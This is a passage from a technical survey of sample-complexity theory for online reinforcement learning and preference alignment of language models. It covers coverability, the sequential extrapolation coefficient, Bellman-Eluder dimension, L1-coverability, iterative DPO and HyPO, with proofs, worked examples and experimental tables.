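where J is the expected reward and π* the policy that maximizes it. An optimistic learner can only suffer regret in a round if it overrates the responses it is about to write. Where offline pessimism leaves the error on the best policy's responses, optimism leaves the error on the learner's own, which are the ones it is about to collect data on.

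The past data limit these errors. Let N_t(y) be the sum of π_i(y) over all earlier rounds i, which is the number of times one would expect y to have come up. Every candidate that passes the test satisfies

Σ_y N_t(y)·e_t(y)² ≤ c·b

for some constant c. But if N_t(y) is zero, this places no limit on e_t(y). Dividing the current policy's probabilities by those of the past data would give infinite ratios in early rounds, so the change of measure from the offline analysis fails.

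Xie and colleagues get around this with a separate burn-in phase for each response. Response y is in its burn-in phase until N_t(y) reaches m(y), the highest probability that any policy gives it. Just before the last round of the phase, N_t(y) is still below m(y), and that round adds at most another m(y). So the probabilities with which the learner writes y during its burn-in phase add up to less than 2·m(y). Since an error is at most 1, the regret from all responses in their burn-in phases is at most

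Σ_y 2·m(y) = 2·C_cov,

however many rounds there are. For the three policies above this is 4.4. Some responses may never leave the burn-in phase, but the limit holds for them too. With H steps, each step adds up to 2·C_cov.

After burn-in, the density ratios are finite. Multiplying and dividing by √N_t(y) and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_t Σ_y π_t(y)·e_t(y) ≤ √( Σ_t Σ_y π_t(y)²/N_t(y) ) · √( Σ_t Σ_y N_t(y)·e_t(y)² ),

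where each response counts only from the end of its burn-in phase. The second square root is at most √(c·b·T), because the limit on past errors applies in each of the T rounds.

The first square root measures how far the learner has to extrapolate. Once N_t(y) ≥ m(y), it is also true that N_t(y) ≥ (N_t(y) + m(y))/2. Using this in the denominator, and replacing one of the two factors π_t(y) with its maximum m(y), shows that the sum under the root is at most

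2·Σ_y m(y)·[ Σ_t π_t(y)/(N_t(y) + m(y)) ].

The sum in square brackets is at most 2·log(1 + T) for every response. To see this, write S_t = N_t(y) + m(y) and u = π_t(y)/S_t. Since u lies between 0 and 1, it is at most 2·log(1 + u), and 1 + u is S_{t+1}/S_t because the next round's total includes π_t(y). Adding up the logarithms over all rounds leaves only the last total and the first:

Σ_t π_t(y)/S_t ≤ 2·log(S_{T+1}/S_1) ≤ 2·log(1 + T),

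because S_1 is m(y) and S_{T+1} is at most (T + 1)·m(y). Theorists call this a potential argument. If the learner gives y its maximum probability in every round, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so most of the cost comes early. m(y) cancels, so a response that no policy writes more than once in a million times has the same limit as a common one.

The sum under the first root is therefore at most 4·C_cov·log(1 + T). Multiplying the two square roots gives a regret of order √(C_cov·b·T·log T) for each step. Substituting for b and summing over the H steps gives the theorem. The burn-in regret does not change the order, because if T is at least C_cov, then C_cov is at most √(C_cov·T), and if T is smaller, the regret cannot exceed T, which is again at most √(C_cov·T).

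### Why collecting data does not remove the cost

C_cov appears twice in the proof, both times because past data constrain the error on a response y only in proportion to N_t(y), which is zero until some policy has given y positive probability. An online learner can choose which unfamiliar responses to try next, but it still has to try them, and the number of attempts this takes depends on how much the policies overlap. If all the good policies produce similar responses, data from one are informative about the others, and the learner soon has few unfamiliar responses left to try.

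In the two-response example, suppose there are two candidate reward functions. Both give A a reward of 0, but one gives B a reward of 1 and the other gives it 0. GOLF picks the function that predicts the higher reward, produces B in the first round and sees whether the prediction was right, so it avoids the long wait for π_ref to produce B. Optimism helps much less when only one of a thousand responses is good, because the learner has to try them one by one and in the worst case reaches the good one last.

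A contextual bandit with K actions shows that this cost can be unavoidable. If for every context and action the class contains a policy that chooses that action there, C_cov equals K, and GOLF's regret is of order √(K·T·log|F|) up to logarithms. Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012), in *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards*, proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. For any algorithm, there is a class of at most N reward functions, including the true one, for which the expected regret is at least of order

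√(K·T·log N/log K).

In their construction, each context has one good action with mean reward 1/2 + ε, and the other actions have mean reward 1/2. The class contains every way of assigning good actions to contexts, so ten actions and six contexts give 10⁶ members. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² tries of an action, so with K actions a learner needs about K/ε² rounds for each context. Learning about one context doesn't help in the others. If there are M contexts and ε is about √(K·M/T), the T rounds are barely enough, and the learner incurs regret of about ε in a large share of them, or about √(K·M·T) in total. Substituting M = log N/log K gives the bound.

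For these problems, the number of samples needed depends on coverability, and neither a sharper proof nor more computation would remove that dependence. However, this is a worst-case result over reward functions. Agarwal and colleagues also showed that for every set of N policies, there is a class of reward functions that has those policies as its greedy policies and allows regret of order log(N/δ), which does not grow with K or T. In such a class, the observed rewards quickly rule out the wrong candidates. C_cov is the same for this class as for the worst case because it depends only on the policies. The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC), which Xie and colleagues introduced alongside coverability, also depends on the candidate functions.

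Some theorists count this factor separately from coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, sets the coverage term to 1 whenever the learner can explore freely. For environments with a finite number of states, it puts the number of states times the number of actions into a separate term for structural complexity. Since C_cov is at most that same product, the two approaches differ largely in which term contains the factor.

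### What else the learner needs

Low coverability alone does not guarantee efficient online learning when there are several steps. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, studied learners that have a class of policies but no value functions. Their measure, the spanning capacity, is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies can reach at a single step in any deterministic environment. They proved that it equals the worst-case coverability over environments. Yet they constructed a policy class with bounded spanning capacity for which an online learner needs more than polynomially many episodes. Bounded spanning capacity is enough if the learner can instead query a simulator at any state and action. Part of the difficulty in the online case is therefore returning to the states one wants to learn about.

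GOLF avoids this problem by making the strong assumption that its class of value functions is complete. Enlarging a class usually makes it more likely to contain the true value function, but it can also make the class incomplete, because the class must then contain the backed-up values of every function added. GLOW, the algorithm that Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning*, does not require completeness. It instead needs a class F that contains the optimal value function and a second class W that contains the density ratios between policies.

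These ratios can be infinite early on, so GLOW cuts them off at a level that rises in proportion to the number of rounds. The cut-off causes an error whenever a policy reaches something new. That error can be large in any one round, but a version of the potential argument shows that over all rounds it adds up to at most C_cov times a logarithm, divided by the rate at which the cut-off rises. If W contains the ratios between each policy and every mixture of past policies, GLOW needs about

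H²·C_cov·log(|F||W|)/ε²

episodes, which matches GOLF except for the size of W. If W contains only the ratios between pairs of policies, the guarantee worsens to H⁴·C_cov²·log(|F||W|)/ε⁴. Amortila and colleagues left open whether coverability and a class containing the optimal value function would be enough by themselves.

None of these bounds includes the computation required. In each round, GOLF has to find the most optimistic candidate among those that fit the data, and no efficient way to do this for a large class is known in general. GLOW has the same drawback. Amortila and colleagues give a more efficient variant that avoids the optimistic search, for learners that also have offline data covering a good policy.

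### Weaker kinds of coverage

Single-policy coverability, the smallest density ratio between the best policy π* and any distribution μ, cannot distinguish easy online problems from hard ones. It equals 1 in every problem, even a bandit with a million actions, because one can always choose μ = π*. The corresponding offline condition, that the data cover the best policy, is enough for a pessimistic learner and is informative because the dataset actually comes from μ. An online learner has to collect its own data, and knowing that data from π* would be useful does not help it find π*.

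A more promising idea is to cover only the mistakes that the candidate functions can make. Xie and colleagues define a generalized concentrability as the smallest C for which every candidate and every policy satisfy

(squared Bellman error under π, summed over steps) ≤ C·(squared Bellman error under μ, summed over steps).

This coefficient can be much smaller than C_conc, because μ may put little or no probability on a response if the other responses are enough to rule out every wrong candidate. In the offline setting, bounding it is sufficient for learning with a complete class. In the online setting, bounding the corresponding coefficient for the best possible μ is far from sufficient.

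The counterexample is a binary tree in which the learner starts at the root and chooses left or right H times. Exactly one of the 2^H possible paths ends in a reward of 1, and the rest end in a reward of 0. At every step, each candidate function assigns the value 1 to one state-action pair and 0 to all others.

Let μ be the data from the winning path. A candidate that makes no Bellman error on this path must assign the value 1 to the last choice, since the observed reward is 1. It must then assign 1 to the choice before, and so on back to the root, so the only such candidate is the true value function. Every wrong candidate therefore makes a squared error of at least 1 somewhere on the winning path. Under any other policy its squared errors add up to at most H, so the generalized coefficient is at most H.

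With 20 choices the coefficient is at most 20, but there are 1,048,576 paths. If the reward is placed at random, a learner has to try about 940,000 paths to have a 90% chance of finding it. C_cov for the tree is 1,048,576, which correctly reflects this difficulty.

The tree satisfies the generalized condition only if the errors are summed over all steps, and Xie and colleagues caution that their lower bound might fail if the condition had to hold at each step separately. This caveat matters when there are many steps and few actions. When a whole response is one action, there is only one step, and a simpler example shows that learning can be hard even when the condition holds. Suppose that one of a thousand responses has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and each candidate function picks a different response as the good one. If μ always writes the good response, every wrong candidate has a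 squared error of 1 under μ and at most 1 under any other policy. The coefficient is therefore 1, but the learner still has to search through a thousand responses.

Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*, relaxed coverability by replacing the maximum of the density ratio with an average of one of its powers. They still obtained regret guarantees for GOLF, under the extra condition that the square roots of the probabilities in μ have a finite sum. For a uniform distribution over n outcomes, that sum is √n.

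## The sequential extrapolation coefficient and averaged coverability

Coverability depends only on the policies, not on how much a learner can infer about one response's reward from another's, so it can be very large even when learning is easy. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, each described by ten known features. Let φ(y) be the feature vector of response y, scaled to have length 1, and let the reward be r(y) = ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩, a sum of the features weighted by unknown weights θ. If no two responses have the same features, each response is the best one when the weights are proportional to its own features. The class of greedy policies then contains a policy for every response, and C_cov is one million. But a learner that sees rewards without noise can work out all ten weights from ten responses with linearly independent features. With noise it needs more data, but the amount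 depends on the number of features, not the number of responses.

### The Bellman-Eluder dimension and its two failures

An older measure does take account of the candidate functions. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi introduced the Bellman-Eluder dimension together with GOLF, the optimistic algorithm whose regret bound contains C_cov. As before, π_t is the policy in round t and e_t is the error of a candidate reward function. The dimension at level ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every round satisfies

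|E_{π_t}[e_t]| > ε_t and √( Σ_{i<t} (E_{π_i}[e_t])² ) ≤ ε_t

for some ε_t of at least ε. In each round, a candidate that looks accurate on all earlier policies turns out to be wrong about the new one. With d features and linear rewards, the dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. However, Xie and colleagues found two ways in which it can make an easy problem look hard.

First, positive and negative errors cancel in an average. Suppose every prompt has 101 independent yes-or-no attributes, each present half the time, and two possible responses, A and B. Each of 100 wrong candidates uses a different attribute. It gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0 when its attribute is present, and the reverse when the attribute is absent. The true rewards depend on the remaining attribute in the same way, but with values of 3/4 and 1/4 instead of 1 and 0.

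Each wrong candidate predicts a reward of 1 for its own greedy policy, which actually earns 1/2, so its average error under that policy is 1/2. Under any other wrong candidate's policy, its average error is zero because it overestimates the reward for half of the responses and underestimates it for the other half. The Bellman-Eluder dimension is therefore at least 100, and adding attributes would increase it without limit. C_cov is at most 2 because there are only two responses. Squared errors cannot cancel, and every wrong candidate has a mean squared error of 5/16 under every policy, so GOLF can rule out all 100 with the same data.

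Xie and colleagues proved the general result with a two-step problem in which C_cov is at most 6 but the dimension grows in proportion to the number of candidates, d. GOLF's regret on this problem is of order √(T·log d), up to logarithmic factors in T. OLIVE, an earlier optimistic algorithm that eliminates candidates by their average error, needs on the order of d episodes. Each wrong candidate predicts a value of 7/8, while the best policy achieves 3/4, and OLIVE cannot eliminate a wrong candidate without running that candidate's policy.

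An obvious repair is to use squared errors for the earlier policies. The second failure remains, because the dimension records only whether an error exceeds the threshold and not by how much. Consider two problems with a million rounds:

- One of 100 responses has an average reward of 0.51, and the others have 0.50.
- In 1% of rounds, a rare prompt arrives with 100 possible responses, of which one has a reward of 1 and the others 0. On all other prompts, every policy writes the same response and the reward is 0.

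In both problems, a wrong candidate overestimates its own policy's reward by 0.01 on average and makes no error on the other wrong candidates' policies. The repaired dimension is about 100 in both. But in the first problem, detecting a difference of 0.01 through noise takes around 10,000 tries of each response, so a million rounds are barely enough and the regret is of order 10,000. In the second, one try of a response on the rare prompt reveals its reward, and trying them all adds at most 99 to the regret.

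Xie and colleagues constructed such problems for every T. Every algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) on some problem of the first kind, while GOLF achieves √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, on the second kind. A bound that depends only on the dimension is the same for both kinds, so it cannot be better than order T^(2/3) for either. But C_cov is 100 in the first problem and 1.99 in the second.

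### Comparing surprise with past fit

The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) avoids both failures. For a single step, Xie and colleagues define it as

SEC = max Σ_{t=1}^{T} (E_{π_t}[e_t])² / max(1, Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[e_t²]),

where the first maximum is over all sequences of T policies from the class and T errors that candidate functions can make. The numerator is the squared surprise, meaning how wrong a candidate is on average about the new policy's responses. The denominator is the candidate's total squared error on the earlier policies, so it is large when the candidate fits past data badly. Replacing small denominators with 1 keeps the ratio finite, and it also makes sense statistically, since noise would hide a total squared error much below 1. With several steps, the Bellman error takes the place of e_t, and the SEC is the largest value for any step.

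Two versions of a small example show how the sum grows. In the first, the responses have unrelated rewards, so a candidate can be wrong about one response and right about all the others. In the second, each reward is a single unknown weight times a known feature. Each round uses a new response with a feature value of 1, and the candidate's error on it is 1.

| Round | Unrelated rewards: past squared error | Term | One shared weight: past squared error | Term |
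|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 5 | | 3.08 |

After 1,000 rounds with 1,000 responses, the total is 1,000 without a shared weight and about 8.5 with one. The total is smaller with a shared weight because a candidate that is still badly wrong about the next response must already have been wrong about the earlier ones.

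The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. As in the proof for coverability, the regret is at most the sum of the surprises E_{π_t}[e_t], and GOLF's test of fit keeps each candidate's past squared error below c·b. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

Σ_t E_{π_t}[e_t] ≤ √SEC · √( Σ_t max(1, Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[e_t²]) ) ≤ √(SEC·c·b·T).

With H steps and a complete class F of value functions, the bound becomes

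Reg(T) ≤ O( H·√(SEC·T·log(TH|F|/δ)) ).

For linear rewards, a potential argument shows that the SEC is at most 4d·log(1 + T/d) if the weight vector has length at most 1/2, which keeps errors below 1. The argument tracks the determinant of a matrix built from the features of past responses. A surprising response must have features that point in a direction earlier responses hardly covered, so it increases the determinant substantially. This cannot happen often because there are only d directions. For ten features and 10,000 rounds, the SEC is at most about 276, compared with a coverability of one million. For a fine grid of weights, log|F| is of order d, so the learner needs about d²/ε² samples, ignoring logarithms.

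Xie and colleagues proved that coverability and the Bellman-Eluder dimension each limit the SEC:

SEC ≤ O(C_cov·log T), and SEC ≤ O((ε²T + dim(ε))·log T) for every ε > 0,

where dim(ε) is the original dimension at level ε. A problem therefore has a small SEC if either its policies overlap heavily or its candidate functions generalize well. In the two problems with a million rounds, the SEC is about 100 for the one with small differences and about 6 for the one with the rare prompt.

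The SEC also avoids the weakness of generalized concentrability. In the earlier example of one rewarded response among a thousand, generalized concentrability is only 1, while the SEC is at least 999 once there are 999 rounds. This is because each wrong candidate can have an error of 1 on the response it ranks highest after having no error on the earlier responses.

The SEC can still overstate the difficulty. Add one more response to this example, with a small reward whose exact value reveals which of the thousand is good. A learner can then find the good response by trying the extra one once. But no candidate ranks the extra response first, so no greedy policy chooses it, and the SEC stays at 999 or more. The SEC reflects how an optimistic learner might explore, and a learner that deliberately looks for information can do better. The decision-estimation coefficient is more general and allows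 for such strategies. As Xie and colleagues note, the algorithm based on it needs a class of models of the whole environment, and its regret grows with the logarithm of that class's size instead of log|F|.

### Eluder and decoupling coefficients

Papers on preference learning often use a close relative of the SEC. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives the definition of the eluder coefficient, which is the smallest d such that every sequence of candidates and responses satisfies

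Σ_t |e_t(y_t)| ≤ √( d·Σ_t (λ + Σ_{i<t} e_t(y_i)²) ),

where both sums over t start at the second round and λ is a small constant. This is the inequality that the SEC proof derives, turned into a definition. It uses errors on individual responses instead of averages under policies. If λ = 1 and the class has a policy for every single response, the Cauchy-Schwarz step above shows that the eluder coefficient is at most the SEC.

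*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses candidate functions that predict the probability that one response beats another, without assuming a hidden reward. The eluder coefficient of this class of functions bounds how wrong a function that fits past comparisons can be about new ones.

*GEC* (2022) extends the idea with the generalized eluder coefficient, which allows measures of misfit other than squared error and lets the data come from a separate exploration policy instead of the candidate's own greedy policy. The paper's informal rule is that optimism and a low coefficient together give sample efficiency. The rule covers environments with finitely many states, linear environments and those with a low Bellman-Eluder dimension.

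This kind of argument also works without optimism. Posterior sampling draws a candidate at random, favoring those that fit the data well, and follows that candidate's greedy policy. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes this approach with a decoupling coefficient, which relates errors under a candidate's own policy to errors on data from other policies. The coefficient is at most the Bellman-Eluder dimension at level 1/T times a factor of order H·log T.

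### Averaging the density ratio

A separate line of work keeps coverability's focus on policies but replaces the largest density ratio with an average. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, define L1-coverability, which for a single step is

Cov_κ = min over mixtures μ of [ max over π in Π of E_π[ π(y)/(μ(y) + κ·π(y)) ] ].

When κ = 0, the expectation is the chi-square coverage of π, so L1-coverability is the best chi-square coverage that a single dataset can give to every policy in the class. A positive κ caps the density ratio at 1/κ, which limits the influence of responses that μ almost never produces. For any error g between 0 and B, the change of measure becomes

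E_π[g] ≤ 2·√(C·E_μ[g²]) + C·κ·B,

where C is the value that μ achieves.

Unlike C_cov, L1-coverability also requires μ to be a mixture of policies in the class, which the learner can produce by running them. To see the effect of each change, suppose 10,000 policies each write the same common response 99% of the time and a response unique to that policy 1% of the time. The table compares them with the three overlapping policies from the coverability example, whose C_cov was 2.2.

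| Density ratio | Allowed data distributions | Three policies | 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Any | 1.79 | 3.96 |
| Average | Mixtures of policies (L1-coverability, κ = 0) | 1.80 | 101 |
| Largest | Any (C_cov) | 2.20 | 101 |
| Largest | Mixtures of policies | 2.33 | 10,000 |

Combining the largest ratio with mixtures badly inflates the result. In any mixture, some policy has a weight of at most 1/10,000, and only that policy produces its private response, so the density ratio for this response is at least 10,000. Amortila and colleagues proved that this version can be infinite even when C_cov is at most 2. L1-coverability never exceeds C_cov, because a response that a policy almost never produces hardly affects that policy's average.

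The average over arbitrary distributions errs in the other direction. Suppose one private response has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. A learner that may run only these policies needs about 100 rounds to see each private response, and on average half a million rounds to find the good one. The value 3.96 comes from a distribution that writes private responses about half the time, which no mixture can do. Amortila and colleagues showed that a small value of this average, C_avg, still helps, since

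Cov_κ ≤ 1 + 2·√(C_avg/κ),

but the resulting guarantees have worse rates. A learner that can write any response it likes does not face this restriction.

L1-coverability also leads to an algorithm whose computational cost is easier to control than GOLF's. CODEX fits a model of the environment to the data so far, computes a mixture of policies with good L1-coverage in that model, and runs a policy drawn from the mixture. It then updates the model and repeats. To obtain a mixture whose L1-coverage is at most 12·H·C_cov, it needs about

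H⁸·C_cov³·log|M|/κ⁴

episodes, where M is the class of models. The algorithm is efficient if fitting the model and planning in it are efficient, but it needs many more samples than GOLF and has to model the environment. The mixture then serves for any reward function, so part of the extra cost buys data that a learner with one particular reward may not need.

Computing a good mixture in a known environment takes no feedback at all. Amortila and colleagues start from a distribution μ with known concentrability C and repeatedly add the policy with the highest average value of

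μ(y)/(N(y) + C·μ(y)),

where N(y) is the sum of the earlier policies' probabilities of y. This favors responses that those policies rarely write. After 1/κ repetitions, an equal mixture of the chosen policies has an L1-coverage of at most 6·C·log(2/κ). When a whole response is one action, the learner already knows the probabilities its policies assign, so finding a mixture for given prompts costs computation but no comparisons. It still has to maximize over the whole policy class at every repetition, which may be difficult for a large language model.

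### Other powers, and the order of the coefficients

The relaxed coverability of Liu and colleagues averages a general power p of the density ratio:

C_p = min over μ of [ max over π in Π of E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y))^p] ].

With p = 2 this is C_avg. They proved that C_p^(1/p) ≤ C_cov, and their regret bound for GOLF has C_p^(1/p) in place of C_cov. This looks like an improvement, but the bound treats a sum over responses as a constant. By the definition of C_p, the highest probability m(y) that any policy gives to y satisfies

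m(y) ≤ C_p^(1/p)·μ(y)^((p−1)/p).

Since C_cov is the sum of m(y), adding up both sides gives

C_cov ≤ C_p^(1/p)·Σ_y μ(y)^((p−1)/p).

The proof uses the right-hand side, so the improvement over coverability disappears once the bound includes the sum. For K responses with one policy for each, the coefficient and the sum are both √K at p = 2, so their product is K, as the known lower bound for bandits requires. At p = 1, the coefficient is 1 in every problem and the sum is the number of responses.

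The remaining coefficients have a clear order, but none of the bounds holds in reverse:

| Bound | Example in which the reverse fails |
|---|---|
| SEC ≤ O(C_cov·log T) | Linear rewards with ten features: SEC at most 276, C_cov one million |
| SEC ≤ O((ε²T + dim(ε))·log T) | Independent attributes: SEC of order log T, dimension unlimited |
| Cov_0 ≤ C_cov | 10,000 policies plus one that writes all private responses equally often: about 4 and 101 |
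| C_avg ≤ Cov_0 | 10,000 policies alone: 3.96 and 101 |

Neither the SEC nor L1-coverability bounds the other in this way. In the linear example, L1-coverability at κ = 0 is one million, the same as C_cov, because each policy produces a single response and averaging its density ratio has no effect. With the extra policy in the third row and unrelated rewards, L1-coverability is about 4, but the SEC reaches at least 100 after a million rounds. The learner could run the extra policy to see private responses quickly, but the SEC allows for a sequence that never uses it.

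## Online learners that sample only from their current policy

GOLF sometimes tries a response because the data don't rule out that it is very good. The online methods that practitioners adopted in 2023 and early 2024 instead sample responses from the current policy, collect verdicts and update, without deliberately seeking out such responses. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. Online DPO adds one pair per round and minimizes the DPO loss over all the data collected so far, while iterative DPO samples a large batch of pairs from each policy and updates less often. Both tended to beat offline DPO in experiments, but their guarantees still assumed that π_ref, or a dataset collected beforehand, covered the good responses.

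### What sampling from the current policy gained

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, found that repeated rounds of training improved results with their own loss function, and they extended DPO to iterative DPO in the same way. Guo and colleagues (2024) replaced the human annotator with a language model, which makes it affordable to label fresh pairs at every training step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this method as online AI feedback.

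Xiong and colleagues compared offline DPO with an iterative version, using equal numbers of labels. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on requests for help and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Offline DPO used 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. The iterative version started with 25,000 of these and collected another 52,000 over three rounds. Its gold reward was 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO and 0.27 for supervised fine-tuning alone, and the gold model scored its responses higher than those of offline DPO 67% of the time.

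Most of that gain did not require new labels from the judge. Xiong and colleagues also fitted a reward model to the offline comparisons, generated new responses in several stages, labeled them with the fitted model and ran DPO on the result. This reached 2.59. The literature therefore uses "online" both for methods that collect new labels from the judge and for methods that only generate new responses and score them with a model fitted to old labels.

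*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline learners that used the same loss function and started from the same human comparisons. The online learner sampled only from its current policy and used a fitted preference model to choose the preferred responses. It reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, though by a smaller margin on two of them, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) later found that online methods leveled off above offline DPO, except for online PPO, a reinforcement learning method that maximizes a fitted reward.

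Tang and colleagues tested whether better coverage explained the gap and concluded that it did not convincingly do so. But by coverage they meant a more diverse set of responses, which a density ratio does not measure. Their offline learner did reliably improve when its data came from a distribution close to the starting policy, which brings the density ratios for policies near the start closer to 1. Their result therefore counts against diversity as an explanation more than against the coefficients in the bounds.

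### Where coverage enters the iterative guarantee

Xiong and colleagues also proved a guarantee for iterative learning, assuming that the reward is a linear function of d known features. In each round, the learner fits a reward function r̂ and computes the optimal policy π_t for r̂. It then samples one response of each pair from π_t and the other from π_ref.

Their decomposition of the shortfall contains two reward errors, E_{π*_β}[r − r̂] and E_{π_t}[r̂ − r]. Comparisons reveal only reward differences, so both errors have to be measured relative to π_ref. The learner's own pairs compare π_t with π_ref, so they directly test the error under π_t. A potential-function argument like the one for the SEC then shows that this error cannot stay large for many rounds. The learner is not designed to sample from π*_β, so its pairs don't directly test the error under that policy. An optimistic learner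 would not have to control that error, but this one uses the best-fit reward without optimism, so it has to rely on the offline data to control it.

Let C_off measure how poorly the offline comparisons determine the average reward difference between π*_β and π_ref, scaled so that it does not shrink merely because the dataset grows. If the offline dataset is about as large as the online one, the learner needs about

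(d² + d·C_off²)/(γ²·ε²)

comparisons to come within ε of the optimum, where γ depends on the range of the rewards. The d² is the cost of learning about the learner's own policies, and d·C_off² is the cost of poor coverage. Xiong and colleagues write C_cov for this constant, but it is not coverability. In the two-response example with offline data from π_ref, C_off² is about 498,000, because only two pairs in a million compare A with B.

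This bound is conservative because it leaves out any coverage of π*_β that the online data add. Xiong and colleagues expect the online data to add substantial coverage once π_t approaches π*_β, and their experiments, in which each round improved on the last, are consistent with that. But their argument applies only if π_t is already getting close to π*_β.

Xiong and colleagues also give a version without C_off. It samples the second response from a policy chosen to be as informative as possible relative to π_t, within a limit on the KL divergence between the two. About d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons are enough, whatever the offline data contain. Choosing this policy is computationally difficult because it requires an uncertainty estimate, and no formula for one exists for neural networks. They suggest substitutes such as taking the best of several samples from π_t.

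### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, asked why generating new responses should help when the human comparisons stay the same. Their answer uses two coverage conditions on π_ref, which also supplies the offline data. Global coverage requires

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

for every possible policy, prompt and response. It is the concentrability of π_ref for the class of all policies. Local coverage requires a bound of the same form, with a constant C_loc, only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most some radius.

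Offline DPO can fail without global coverage because its loss involves only the responses in the data. Suppose π_ref writes y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. The loss then depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, so moving probability from both to y₃ in proportion leaves it unchanged. Song and colleagues showed that the problem persists even if DPO learns the rewards of y₁ and y₂ individually, up to a small error. Let β = 0.05, and suppose the policy's implied rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.01. Each probability is then exp(−0.01/0.05), or about 82%, of what it should be, and the remaining 18% of the total probability goes to y₃. Since π_ref(y₃) = 0, the KL divergence is infinite and J_β is minus infinity.

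A language model normally gives every response some positive probability, so its KL divergence would be finite, but the loss can still be large. If π_ref(y₃) is exp(−100) (50 tokens with a typical probability of 13.5% each), the misplaced 18% adds about 0.9 to the KL penalty, which is nearly the whole range of the rewards in the two-response example.

With global coverage, Song and colleagues bound DPO's shortfall by a constant times C_glo·√s, where s is the mean squared reward error on the data. The coefficient is outside the square root because their proof compares a response from π*_β with one from the learned policy. Both distributions differ from the one that generated the data, so the density ratio of the pair can be as large as C_glo². Under this bound, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of C_glo. The proofs for pessimistic learners avoid this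 by drawing one of the two responses from π_ref.

The standard two-stage method fits a reward model r̂ to the comparisons and then maximizes E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), using samples from the current policy. Its policy cannot drift arbitrarily far. The learned policy π̂ does at least as well on this objective as π_ref, which has no penalty, so

β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ E_π̂[r̂] − E_{π_ref}[r̂].

If the estimated rewards differ by at most 1, the right-hand side is at most 1 and the KL divergence is at most 1/β. Local coverage within that radius is then enough to bound the shortfall by a constant times C_loc·√s. The argument depends on a bounded reward model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unbounded rewards for y₃ would fail in the same way as DPO, but practitioners usually clip or normalize rewards.

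C_loc is never larger than C_glo, but it need not be much smaller. In the two-response example with β = 0.05, the radius is 20. The policy that always writes B has a KL divergence of 13.8, which is within this radius, so both coefficients equal one million. With β = 0.2, the radius is 5, which still admits a policy that writes B 41% of the time. That policy's density ratio is about 411,000, while the ratio for π*_β is only 148. A ratio this large fits within the radius because the KL divergence depends on the ratio's logarithm, which also made the KL penalty too weak in offline learning. For the same reason, Song and colleagues conjectured that covering the optimal policy alone is not enough for the two-stage method.

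Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use the same local condition, which they call local reverse-KL coverage. "Reverse" means that the divergence averages over the learner's own responses. Their algorithm rejects any update that moves the policy outside a fixed KL radius, and they bound its shortfall against the best policy within that radius by C_loc·√s, with s now measured on reward differences. They note that limiting the divergence does not guarantee a small density ratio, so they assume coverage separately. The version they run on language models shortens its steps instead of rejecting updates when a length-adjusted estimate of the divergence is high, and the theorem does not apply to it.

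Both conditions treat each response separately, as if its reward could not be inferred from others. Song and colleagues tested a case where it could, using 100 responses with 16 features each and a reward linear in those features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response was not among those 50, yet both DPO and the two-stage method increased its probability while reducing that of the preferred responses in the data. In a second test, with 500 responses whose rewards were unrelated and data on half of them, DPO also moved probability to unseen responses, but the data contained no information about which of these were good.

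### HyPO: new samples without new labels

One way to address an unbounded KL divergence is to add a limit on it to DPO. Song and colleagues showed that discarding every policy outside the KL radius would give DPO the same kind of guarantee as the two-stage method. Checking every policy is impractical, so their algorithm, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds a penalty λ·KL(π‖π_ref) to the DPO loss. The comparisons still come from the offline dataset. To estimate the penalty, HyPO samples responses from the current policy and compares their probabilities under π and π_ref. These samples don't need labels, so the penalty requires more computation but no additional comparisons.

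The first experiment used a summarization dataset and two small Pythia models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure is an average over three runs:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

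The reduction in KL divergence is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviations are about 2.5 points. When trained for five passes through the data, the larger model also drifted less from π_ref with HyPO than with DPO.

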